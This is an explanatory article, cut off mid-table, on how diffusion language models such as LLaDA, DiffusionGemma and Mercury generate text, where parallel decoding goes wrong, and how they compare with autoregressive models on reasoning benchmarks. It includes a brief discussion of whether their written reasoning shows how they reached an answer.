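# Diffusion language models and reasoning by parallel refinement

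## How diffusion language models produce text

A diffusion language model writes text by revising it. It starts with positions that are all blank or filled with random words, and turns them into finished text over a series of passes, working on every position at once. Most language models in use today write one small piece at a time, from left to right, and never revise what they have written. Diffusion came to text from image generation, where it is the dominant method, and researchers have been adapting it to language since 2021.

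Diffusion and autoregressive language models can produce the same text, word for word, through different processes. The difference matters to anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to find out how the model reached its answer.

### One token at a time, or a whole canvas

Language models process and generate text as tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary usually has a hundred thousand or more.

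An autoregressive model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and runs again. The probability of a text is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, with each token conditional on the ones before it. Generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs of the network. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. In an autoregressive chain of thought, each token can affect only the tokens after it.

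Generating text one token at a time has been hard to beat. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) attributes the method's success to dividing one difficult task into many small ones of the same kind, which a network can practise in parallel during training. The drawback appears when the model generates text. A chip serving a single user spends far more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026). Predicting many tokens per run uses the chip's idle computing capacity.

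A diffusion model produces text on a canvas, a fixed number of positions that it fills and revises together. Each denoising step consists of one pass of the network over the whole canvas, followed by an update of its contents. The contents after any step but the last are called an intermediate draft, and the full series of drafts and predictions is called the denoising trajectory. DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's open diffusion model, finishes a 256-token canvas in about 12 steps on average, while an autoregressive model would need 256 passes to produce the same number of tokens.

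In his earlier essay, *Diffusion language models* (2023), Dieleman acknowledges that people speak and read one word after another. But someone drafting a paragraph usually settles the main ideas first and the wording later, which looks more like denoising than generating words in order. He gives the comparison little weight because a machine doesn't have to copy nature to work, just as planes fly without flapping their wings.

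### How LLaDA learns to fill in blanks

"Diffusion" refers to how these models learn. During training, a network learns to undo gradual damage to clean data. For images, the damage is random noise added to the pixel values. Tokens have no in-between values (nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "seven"), so masked diffusion replaces them with a blank symbol.

The clearest example is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch at a size of 8 billion parameters. One round of its training goes like this. The procedure takes a passage from the training data, normally 4,096 tokens long, and draws a number t at random between 0 and 1. It then goes through the passage and blanks each token with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.1 the passage has a few holes, and at t = 0.95 hardly anything remains. The network sees the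 damaged passage and predicts the missing token at every blank. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = − average of [ (1/t) × Σ log p(true token at position i | damaged passage) ]

with the sum running over the blank positions only. Tokens that are still visible count for nothing.

The factor 1/t keeps passages with many blanks from dominating the training merely because they have more tokens to predict. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the network gives the true token a probability of one half at every blank. At t = 0.2, about two tokens are blank, so the sum is 2 × ln 2, and dividing by 0.2 gives 6.9. At t = 0.8, about eight are blank, and 8 × ln 2 divided by 0.8 is also 6.9.

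Earlier theoretical work proved that, with this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to real text. Older fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT masked a fixed share of each text and had no such guarantee. They were also never trained on fully masked text, which LLaDA starts from when it generates.

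Nie and colleagues point out that training with this formula is equivalent to training an autoregressive model on every possible order of the tokens, including left to right. The network learns to predict any token from any selection of the others.

To make these predictions, LLaDA has to use tokens on both sides of each position. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, each position draws on others through attention. Autoregressive models apply a causal mask, which stops a position from drawing on anything to its right. LLaDA has no such mask, so a token already in place at position 50 can affect the prediction at position 5. This slows generation. An autoregressive model can reuse its intermediate results for earlier tokens because later tokens don't change them. In LLaDA, a new token at any position can change the results for all the others, so the network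 recomputes the whole sequence at every step.

In a further training stage, Nie and colleagues taught LLaDA to answer questions using 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking tokens only in the responses. They padded short responses with end-of-text tokens and trained the model to predict these like any others, so that it could give a short answer by filling the leftover space with padding.

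### The sampling loop

To write, LLaDA starts with the prompt and a response made wholly of blanks. The user sets the length of the response, L, and the number of steps, N. A clock then runs from t = 1 down to 0 in N equal ticks, and at each tick, from time t to an earlier noise level s, two things happen:

1. The network predicts a token for every blank position simultaneously.
2. The sampler keeps some of these predictions and turns the rest back into blanks. The share it turns back is s/t.

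With four steps, the shares are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so each step fills another quarter of the canvas. The rule makes generation match the masking used in training. Halfway through, half the tokens are blank, as in a training passage at t = 0.5.

In theory the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep. In practice Nie and colleagues usually keep the ones in which the network has most confidence, meaning those with the highest probability, and return the least confident to blanks. They call this low-confidence remasking. The word can mislead. In LLaDA, remasking applies only to predictions made in the current step. The algorithm gives any token kept on an earlier step a confidence of 1, so it stays until the end, even if the text that grows up around it makes it look wrong. (The comment in the published pseudocode has the count the wrong way round. The number it marks for blanking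 is the number that should stay filled.)

The choice of rule matters a good deal. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, keeping the most confident predictions raised the basic LLaDA model's score from 52.3 to 64.7 percent. The same change cut the score of the version trained to answer questions from 72.0 to 12.9 percent. Because of the padding, that version gave end-of-text tokens such high confidence that ranking by confidence filled the canvas with them. Dividing the response into blocks of 32 tokens and completing them from left to right raised the score to 73.8 percent.

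Using fewer steps makes the model faster but usually makes its output worse. Nie and colleagues fixed the response length at 1,024 tokens and found that accuracy in arithmetic and programming rose as the number of steps approached 1,024. At 1,024 steps, the model places one token per pass and loses its speed advantage.

### A sum worked in four steps

In this example, the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and buys 5 more pens. How many pens does he have now?" The response has twelve positions, and each number or sign counts as one token. The sampler takes four steps, so it keeps three new tokens per step. The predictions are invented to show the procedure, and an underscore marks each blank.

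| Step | The network's prediction for every position | Draft after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `3 × 3 = 12 , 3 + 4 = 12 .` | `_ _ _ = _ _ _ _ _ = _ .` |
| 2 | `3 × 4 = 12 , 4 + 5 = 12 .` | `3 _ 4 = _ _ _ _ 5 = _ .` |
| 3 | `3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 5 = 17 .` | `3 × 4 = _ _ _ + 5 = 17 .` |
| 4 | `3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 5 = 17 .` | `3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 5 = 17 .` |

On the first step, the network has only the question as context. Each of its twelve guesses is plausible alone, but together they make no sense, since 3 × 3 is not 12. The sampler keeps the guesses most likely to be right, the two equals signs and the full stop, and discards the rest. On the second step, these symbols indicate that the text contains two short equations, and the network fills in the numbers from the question. The third step adds the two operators and the answer, and the fourth fills the remaining positions.

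After step 3, the canvas contains the answer 17, but the 12 that it depends on is still blank. The network also predicted 12 during that pass, but in this example with less confidence, so the sampler discarded the prediction. LLaDA carries only the tokens on the canvas from one step to the next, so the network must have gone from 3, 4 and 5 to 17 in a single pass. An autoregressive model writing the same line would have written 12 first and used it as input when predicting 17.

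Nie and colleagues print a real decoding of the same sort. In the problem, a runner covers 12 kilometres an hour for four hours and 6 kilometres an hour for four more. LLaDA's answer contains the steps 12 × 4 = 48, 6 × 4 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. Shading on each token marks how early or late in the process the model predicted it, which the text alone doesn't show.

### Why tokens chosen together may not fit together

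The first row of the table shows a weakness that all models of this kind share. Within one step, the network gives a separate set of probabilities for each position, and the sampler draws from each set independently.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with city names. Suppose the context allows "New York" and "Mexico City", each with probability one half. A perfect model then gives "New" and "Mexico" probability one half each at the first position, and does the same for "York" and "City" at the second. These probabilities are correct, but a sampler that draws both positions at once will produce "New City" a quarter of the time and "Mexico York" another quarter.

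Taking the most likely token at each position can still produce words that don't belong together. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which "Harry Wars" comes out as the most probable pair. This could happen if, to use invented figures, the true probabilities were 40 percent for "Harry Potter", 35 percent for "Star Wars" and 25 percent for "Clone Wars". "Harry" would be the most likely first word and "Wars" the most likely second word, at 60 percent, even though the two never occur together.

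Better training would not remove the error either. Kang and colleagues measure it with total correlation, which is the sum of the uncertainties of each position taken alone minus the uncertainty of the whole. In the two-cities example, each position carries one bit of uncertainty and the pair also carries one, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. They prove that the gap between what the model writes and the true distribution is at least the total correlation among the tokens placed in the same step, summed over the steps. With the best choice of which tokens to place together, this minimum never increases as the number of steps grows, and it reaches zero when the model places one token at a time.

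Filling several positions at once causes more errors in some tasks than in others. Copying a list is safe because the input determines every position. Shuffling a list is highly error-prone because each item placed rules out that item everywhere else. If four items are placed two at a time, even an ideal model succeeds with probability 3/4 on the first pair and 1/2 on the second, or 3/8 overall. The overall probability falls towards zero as the list gets longer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaDA on such lists and found the predicted decline.

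Placing only tokens whose confidence exceeds a threshold helps with shuffling. When several items are left, no token at any position is more than 50 percent likely, so the sampler places one token at a time and shuffles the list correctly. The same rule fails when the task is to replace one randomly chosen item in a list of ten, because each item is 90 percent likely to stay the same. If the threshold is 80 percent and the sampler takes the most likely token at each position, it copies all ten items at once and replaces none.

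Another pass does generally help. Once "New" is in place, the next pass can give "York" nearly all the probability. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that sequential writing and repeated refinement both let later choices take account of earlier ones. But repeated refinement needs a sampler that can change tokens it has already placed. LLaDA's sampler cannot, so if it places "New" and "City" in the same step, "New City" remains in the text.

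### Random tokens in place of blanks

DiffusionGemma avoids this by training on text corrupted with random tokens from the vocabulary instead of blanks, so the network learns that any token in its input may be wrong. This is called uniform-state or multinomial diffusion.

The model starts with 256 random tokens. At each step the network produces probabilities for every position, including those that already hold good text, and the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is close to zero when nearly all the probability sits on one token. Starting with the most certain position, the sampler accepts tokens until their entropies add up to a small limit, 0.1 in the recommended settings, and fills every other position with a fresh random token. The next step repeats this procedure, so an accepted token survives only if its position's entropy is still low enough, and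 even then the new draw may put a different token there. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), a paper on speeding the model up, also notes that a later step can revoke an acceptance.

The loop runs for at most 48 steps. It stops earlier if the average entropy over the canvas has dropped below 0.005 and the top prediction at every position is the same as on the previous step. DiffusionGemma also passes its predictions from one step to the next along with the tokens, a technique called self-conditioning.

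Drafts are harder to read when the model is free to revise them. *One Block Ahead* (2026) observes that in masked diffusion, the remaining blanks show how much of a block is finished. On a canvas of random tokens, an accepted word looks the same as a stray one, so readers need the sampler's record of what it accepted to tell them apart.

### Noise on vectors

Continuous diffusion uses the same method as image diffusion. Every language model turns tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the network can calculate with. According to Dieleman, discrete and continuous methods differ in the order of their steps. Discrete methods damage the tokens and then embed them, while continuous methods embed the tokens first and then add random noise to the embeddings.

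The network learns to recover clean embeddings from noisy ones. To generate text, it starts with vectors of pure noise and moves each one a little closer to a meaningful embedding at every step. The program turns the vectors into words only at the end, in the simplest case by choosing the token with the nearest embedding. It can round them to words at any earlier point, but the rounded words lose some of the information that the next step will use.

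In continuous models, noise can damage a word gradually, whereas blanking removes it all at once. In a well-arranged space, a little noise might make "cat" indistinguishable from "dog" while both remain far from "umbrella". A position can also stay between two candidate words for many steps. And because continuous models don't have to draw tokens independently, in theory even a single step can produce "New York" or "Mexico City" but never a mixture of the two.

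In continuous diffusion models, most noise levels either leave a token's identity intact or erase it, so developers have to tune the noise carefully to stay in the narrow useful range between. If the embeddings are learned along with the rest of the model, training can make them all the same, which makes the prediction task trivial. The DiffusionGemma Team, whose own model is discrete, adds that vectors can drift into regions that correspond to no word and then be rounded to unrelated tokens.

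### Where the ideas came from

The first attempts to apply diffusion to text date from 2021, and the most influential was D3PM. It used a table of the probabilities that each token turns into each other token as the damage proceeds. One version of the table turns tokens into blanks, another turns them into random tokens, and others favour replacements similar in meaning. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the tables based on meaning were harder to tune and less stable than the one that produces blanks.

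Li and colleagues (2022) began the continuous branch a year later with *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*. They mapped words to vectors, applied image-style diffusion to the vectors and rounded the results back to words. They found that learning the embeddings together with the model worked better than fixing them beforehand. Similar papers followed, but work on this approach nearly stopped after 2023. Dieleman, who worked on two of those papers, can only guess why. One possible reason he gives is that, in a 2023 measurement, training a continuous model was 64 times less efficient than training an autoregressive one.

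Masked diffusion also became much simpler. In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), Sahoo and colleagues trained their model on a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses, without D3PM's more complex methods, and got better results than people had thought the approach could give. LLaDA's loss has the same form. In *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), Yu, Li and Wang say they think such simplifications made large diffusion language models practical. They also point out that a masked model cannot revise a token once it has filled it in, and describe hybrids of blanks and random tokens meant to get around this. Continuous methods became prominent again in 2026. Dieleman thinks the main reason is that they are easier to compress into very few steps.

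### Blocks, and the order of writing

Most practical systems write in blocks, because a canvas has a fixed length and answers vary in length. Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how DiffusionGemma does this in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). The model denoises one canvas until it is done, adds the finished tokens to the prompt, and starts a new canvas that can draw on all the text so far. It repeats this until it produces an end-of-turn token. A thousand-token answer takes four canvases.

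While a canvas is open, the model can change any token on it, but once the canvas closes, the block is final and the model reads it as it reads the prompt. As in an autoregressive model, no position in the finished text draws on anything to its right, so the model can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them.

Block length therefore determines how much of the text generation works by diffusion. With one-token blocks, the model would be autoregressive. Nie and colleagues, who call the method semi-autoregressive, used 8-token blocks for one set of arithmetic problems, which leaves very little room for generating tokens out of order. For a harder set, they treated all 256 tokens of the response as one block.

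An autoregressive model generates its chain of thought in reading order, so any text it drew on when writing line five is in the prompt or in lines one to four. People who read these traces for signs of error or bad intent rely on this, often without saying so. DiffusionGemma guarantees this order from one 256-token canvas to the next, but not within a canvas, which can hold a whole short argument and its conclusion. Engels and colleagues note that within a canvas, a later token can influence an earlier one and the model can revise a token while denoising, and that the text need not show either. The finished line about Tom's pens reads 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 whether the model produced the 12 before or after the 17. This raises the question of how much a reader can still learn from such text about how the model reached its answer.

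## The models in use, from LLaDA to Mercury 3 and DiffusionGemma

What researchers can learn about a diffusion model's reasoning depends partly on whether its developer releases the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma's weights, so anyone can run the model and save every intermediate draft. Inception, a California company, sells access to its more capable Mercury models but keeps their weights private. Researchers who want to examine a diffusion model's internals therefore use DiffusionGemma or other open models, such as the LLaDA family.

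### From LLaDA to LLaDA2.0

LLaDA, released in February 2025, has 8 billion parameters (weights) and scored close to Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size. Dream 7B, from the same year, needed less training compute because it started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model. Both are small research models and are now well behind newer models.

Companies were more interested in speed. Inception launched the first Mercury as a commercial product in 2025. On 20 May 2025, Google's *Gemini Diffusion* (2025) announced an experimental demo with a waiting list. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, the model solved 30.9 percent of LiveCodeBench's programming problems, against 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model. In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) recalls recording the preview at 857 tokens per second and hearing nothing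 more about it from Google for a year.

LLaDA2.0 brought the open models up to 100 billion parameters in December 2025. Its developers converted an autoregressive model, which has become common practice because training from scratch costs much more. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) lists what recent open models add to simple masked diffusion, including writing in blocks, built-in error correction and training that cuts the number of steps. DiffusionGemma has all three.

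### What DiffusionGemma is made of

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). It built the model by converting Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model that takes text and images as input. The conversion also draws on the Gemini Diffusion research, according to Google DeepMind's *Blazing fast inference*.

The model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token because it is a mixture of experts. Each expert layer holds 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and a token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. In compressed form, the model fits into 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer can have.

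DiffusionGemma uses a single set of weights both to encode the prompt and finished canvases with a causal mask, exactly as Gemma 4 would, and to denoise the current canvas with bidirectional attention. The conversion adds a block of 7.8 million parameters for self-conditioning, about 0.03 percent of the total. Because so little has changed, the model can still generate text one token at a time with the same weights.

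DiffusionGemma's canvas starts from random tokens and never holds blanks, according to both the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* and Engels and colleagues, so some papers are wrong to call it a masked diffusion model. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* adds to the confusion with the phrase "random placeholder tokens".

### How strict the sampler is

The sampler's entropy limit of 0.1 per step is strict. If the network gives one token a probability of 99 percent and a single other token 1 percent at every position, each position has an entropy of 0.056 (using natural logarithms), and the sampler accepts only two positions. At 99.9 percent, the entropy falls to 0.008 and the sampler accepts 13. The rule leaves the last accepted position out of the entropy sum, so the sampler always accepts at least one position, however uncertain the network is.

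These probabilities are calculated after the sampler divides the network's raw scores by a temperature below 1, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The temperature starts at 0.8 and falls steadily towards 0.4 at step 48, but most canvases finish long before then. For a canvas that stops after 12 steps, the temperature falls only to about 0.71.

The number of steps varies with the task. In thinking mode, school arithmetic problems took 9.1 steps on average and competitive programming problems took 17.1. When the loop ends, the program outputs the network's top prediction at every position. The canvas the network read on its last pass may still have held some random tokens, so the finished text can differ from every earlier version of the canvas.

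### Two stages of training

Converting Gemma 4 took less than a tenth of the tokens Google DeepMind had used to train it. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples with known right answers. Like LLaDA's training, the procedure damages each canvas, but it uses random tokens instead of blanks and computes the loss over all 256 positions, including the undamaged ones.

The model learned to give direct answers fairly quickly, but learning to reason took much longer. Early in training, its chains of thought often collapsed into stuttering or loops. Even at the end of this stage, its scores kept rising up to 192 steps per canvas, which is close to placing one token at a time. With a limit of 48 steps, it often started a sensible argument and then repeated the same token. A model stuck in a loop assigns very high probability to the repeated token, so its entropy dropped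 and the stopping rule ended the canvas early.

The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, with sampler distillation, which trains it to produce in a few steps what previously took many. The model serves as its own teacher. It generates denoising trajectories with a generous step limit, and each update pushes it both towards higher reward and towards reaching the same quality in fewer steps. As the model's predictions become more certain, the stopping rule ends the teacher's trajectories sooner, so the model learns from increasingly short examples.

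This stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench by 10 points. It also increased the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20 and cut the length of outputs almost in half, whereas reinforcement learning on autoregressive models often produces longer chains of thought. Further training kept reducing the number of steps even after the reward had levelled off. Anyone trying to follow the model's reasoning now has less to examine, because there are fewer drafts per canvas and the final text is shorter.

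### Thinking mode and speed

DiffusionGemma can write a chain of thought before its answer. According to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026), the user turns this on with a marker at the start of the system prompt, and the model puts its reasoning between tags. Across seven benchmarks, the output averaged 4,001 tokens with thinking and 829 without, or about 16 canvases compared with four. Because each canvas is final before the next one starts, a long chain of thought is mostly sequential.

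Thinking raised the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 50.8 to 69.1 percent, but lowered it on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 66.0 to 54.3. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the drop to a bug in which the model, on prompts with images, sometimes leaves out the tag that ends its reasoning, even when the reasoning is right.

Each canvas needs a dozen or so denoising passes and one more to add the finished text to the context, so the model generates roughly 20 tokens per pass. A pass takes 13.56 milliseconds on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, which gives about 1,500 tokens per second. Each pass handles 256 times as many tokens as a pass of Gemma 4 but takes only 3.2 times as long, because much of the time is spent loading weights. The gap in time would be smaller without the mixture of experts, because one token uses eight experts per layer while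 a whole canvas uses about 84, so more weights have to be loaded.

Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with a helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. DiffusionGemma's speed advantage shrinks as more people share the chip, and at around 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model starts to produce more text in total. Google intends DiffusionGemma for people who run a model on their own machines.

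### Mercury 3

Inception released Mercury 2 in February 2026, Mercury 2.5 on 8 September and Mercury 3 on 19 October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1 and scores about three times as high across standard benchmarks. Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second and accepts up to a million tokens of context. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports 1,107 tokens per second and a 260,000-token context for Mercury 2.5, so the larger Mercury 3 is hardly any slower.

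Inception compared Mercury 3 with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercury 3 beats both across a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an interview in which Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, was more modest, calling the model "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models". TinyFish, a company with early access, tried it on 50 live web-navigation tasks. Mercury 3 completed half, more than GPT-6.1-Sol did, but 50 tasks in one company's software is a small test.

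Inception reported a 40 percent gain in intelligence from Mercury 2 to Mercury 2.5. Artificial Analysis' *Inception* scores Mercury 2.5 slightly lower than Mercury 2 on its own index, at 12 against 14, and measured the newer model's speed at 746 tokens per second. The choice of benchmarks evidently makes a big difference, which is some reason not to rely too heavily on narrow wins.

Inception discloses very little about how Mercury 3 works. It gives the model's size only as a multiple of Mercury 1's, with no parameter count. The launch announcement omits the canvas length, the number of steps, whether the model starts from blanks, random tokens or noisy vectors, and what passes from one step to the next besides text. Without these details, outsiders can't work out how much computation Mercury 3 does between states that people could read.

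Mercury 3 appears to be the newest large diffusion language model as of early December 2026. Google does not seem to have released a diffusion version of any of its main Gemini models.

### How they compare with autoregressive models

The strongest autoregressive models are well ahead of every diffusion model. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which copies the Artificial Analysis rankings from June 2026, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first with a score of 61.4. Design for Online's *Inception* gives Mercury 2 a score of 32.8, probably on the same version of the index. Mercury 3 has since narrowed the gap with the leading companies' small models, which are weaker than their best ones.

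Among models of more similar size, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives these results, in percent except for speed:

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, autoregressive | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
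| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion, 14B | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |

LLaDA 2.1 Flash is the successor to LLaDA2.0, and Nemotron Diffusion is NVIDIA's open model. The speeds are only roughly comparable because LLaDA 2.1 Flash ran on eight newer chips and Mercury 2 ran on Inception's own service. Some of the scores for LLaDA 2.1 Flash look wrong. It got 80 percent on AIME but only 45 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model that can solve AIME problems can surely solve those in GSM8K, so the low score more likely reflects the format of its answers than its arithmetic.

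DiffusionGemma does worse than Gemma 4 on 14 of the 15 tests that NVIDIA lists. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where, without tools, DiffusionGemma scored 11.0 percent and Gemma 4 scored 8.7 percent. Google DeepMind attributes the gap to the short conversion, to design choices inherited from an autoregressive model, and to a second training stage that made the model faster but somewhat reduced its quality. It also thinks the model's short outputs keep it from getting the full benefit of longer reasoning.

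The third row of the table helps separate these causes because it comes from the same weights as the second. On AIME, writing one token at a time closes about 15 points of the 19-point gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. Most of that gap seems to come from how the model generates text, and comparatively little from damage to what Gemma 4 had learned. On LiveCodeBench, the same switch closes only about 2 points of an 8-point gap. Some of the gain may come from longer outputs, since the model wrote 5,184 tokens on average in this mode and 4,001 by diffusion.

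## The case for reasoning by parallel refinement

Diffusion models still trail autoregressive models of similar size on most reasoning benchmarks, and companies build them mainly for speed. Some researchers also think revising a whole draft is a better way to reason, and they make three claims. The steps of a solution don't always become clear in reading order, so a model shouldn't have to write them in that order. A model that can revise its draft can fix an early mistake that becomes apparent later in the text. And a model can spend more denoising steps on a harder problem, which trades computing time for accuracy.

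The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* makes the first claim, arguing that an autoregressive model works in a single pass and cannot revise a token once it has generated it, which makes it poorly suited to filling gaps, editing around fixed passages, and planning. *Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second claim, comparing refinement to rereading a draft argument and finding that the conclusion conflicts with something on the first page.

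### Puzzles that punish an early commitment

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 16, 4, 40 and 51, one way to reach 87 is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, gave this problem to an autoregressive model, which wrote 51 − 40 = 11, 16 × 4 = 64 and 11 + 64 = 87. The last sum is false because the model had by then used all the given numbers and couldn't reach 87, so it wrote the target anyway.

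Ye and colleagues call this "The Regretful Compromise", and it was common. On four-number problems, the autoregressive model miscalculated 0.2 percent of first equations, 7.2 percent of second equations and 48.9 percent of third equations. It could do the arithmetic, but it had made a bad choice at the start that it could not revise.

To isolate the cause, they built a simpler test. The input is a shuffled list of links between numbered points, plus a start and a goal, and the model must write out the path. One false trail branches off the path, and at the fork the model has to look several links ahead to see which branch reaches the goal. With 50,000 training examples, small autoregressive models barely beat guessing when they had to look two or more links ahead, while a diffusion model of the same size made no errors. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a much larger autoregressive model already trained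 on ordinary text, fixed the problem, but enlarging the original autoregressive model from 6 million to 1.5 billion parameters didn't.

They explain this by how the models are trained. An autoregressive model always has to learn the right choice at the fork from the earlier text alone, which is hard. A diffusion model learns the same choice under many different patterns of blanks. Some patterns leave the later links visible, which makes the choice easy, and what the network learns from these cases helps with the hard ones.

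Their own model, MGDM, also puts more weight on the tokens it finds difficult. If the network gives the true token probability p, the extra weight is α(1 − p)^β. In the best setting α is 0.25 and β is 2, so a token predicted at 10 percent counts 81 times as much as one predicted at 90 percent. This raised accuracy on four-number Countdown from 87.0 to 91.5 percent. The main results, in percent of problems solved, were:

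| Model | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 85M parameters, autoregressive | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned, autoregressive | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| MGDM, 6M | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| MGDM, 85M | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |
| MGDM, 303M | 99.9 | 88.3 | 39.0 |

On Sudoku, a 6-million-parameter MGDM solved every test puzzle, while LLaMA 13B solved 32.9 percent. When the task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logic formula, the diffusion model's lead grew with the number of variables.

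Refinement explains only part of these large margins. With a single denoising step, and so no refinement, MGDM still solved 75 percent of four-number problems, compared with 45.8 percent for the autoregressive model. Most of the advantage there must come from what the network learned in training. On five-number problems, MGDM solved only 12.7 percent with one step, and further steps raised that to 46.6 percent.

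Most of the autoregressive models were also at a disadvantage because they had to write the solution straight out. A model with room to write a chain of thought can try combinations and discard them before it answers. Ye and colleagues did include one autoregressive model trained on such searches, and it solved 54.2 percent of the puzzles with four numbers, more than the others but far fewer than MGDM. For five numbers, the written searches could run to 60,000 tokens. They also compared MGDM with GPT-4 on the related Game of 24. MGDM solved 76 percent. GPT-4 solved 4 percent with a plain chain of thought and 74 percent with an added search program, which used 186 times as many tokens as MGDM. But MGDM had trained on half a million puzzles of this kind, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, before developers trained models to write long reasoning.

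### Diffusion of Thought

The Countdown solutions are only three or four lines long. In *Diffusion of Thought*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a diffusion model could also produce a chain of thought for ordinary word problems. Their models are tiny by today's standards and their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work adopted the method and much of the argument.

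The program places the problem, the working and the answer in one sequence. It adds noise only to the working and the answer, so the problem stays intact. At each denoising step, the network predicts every line of the working at once. An earlier way of steering diffusion models, which nudged the whole text towards the prompt, reached only 0.5 percent accuracy because it let the problem change. In one example, "Two trains" became "Three trains".

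A second version produces one line of reasoning per round. The model denoises the first line until it is finished, appends it to the problem, and then denoises the second line conditioned on both. It repeats this until it ends a line with a stop token. This gives up some parallelism so that later lines can build on finished ones, much as DiffusionGemma does with its canvases.

Ye and colleagues added two kinds of training to teach the model to correct itself. In ordinary diffusion training, the model trains only on correct solutions with noise added. During generation, it works from its own earlier guess, which may contain mistakes that random noise never produces. So in a small share of cases, the first kind of training has the model guess from a very noisy draft, adds noise to that guess, and trains the model to recover the correct solution from the result. The second kind, for the line-by-line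 version, occasionally adds noise to finished lines too, so that the model learns to write a line even when an earlier one contains a mistake. The gains on grade-school maths were modest, at 1.4 points for the first and 2.2 for the second.

Ye and colleagues print several drafts in full. In one problem, a boy sells 43 brownies at $3 and 23 slices of cheesecake at $4. The first draft says 43 × 3 = 123 and gets everything after that wrong too. The second has both products right, 129 and 92, but adds them to 111. The third has the correct total, 221. The model corrected the sum one step after it corrected the products, as one would hope if it were using its drafts to reason.

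In a stranger case, the problem is to find how many tomatoes a cook used to make 32 ounces of sauce. Each 16-ounce can holds three tomatoes, which lose half their volume in cooking. One draft reads 32 ÷ 16 = 2, 2 × 3 = 4, 4 × 3 = 12. The answer, 12 tomatoes, is right, but the second line is false. On the next step, the model changes that line to 2 × 2 = 4. This is evidence, as Ye and colleagues say, that later lines can help correct earlier ones. But it also means that the model produced the right answer before it produced a valid argument for it, and the finished text doesn't show this.

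The table gives accuracy in percent. The GSM8K set of school word problems includes extra training data here. "Implicit" is a method that trains an autoregressive model to work through problems in its internal layers instead of writing out the steps.

| Model | 4-digit multiplication | 5-digit multiplication | Boolean logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M), answer only | 28.7 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 13.3 |
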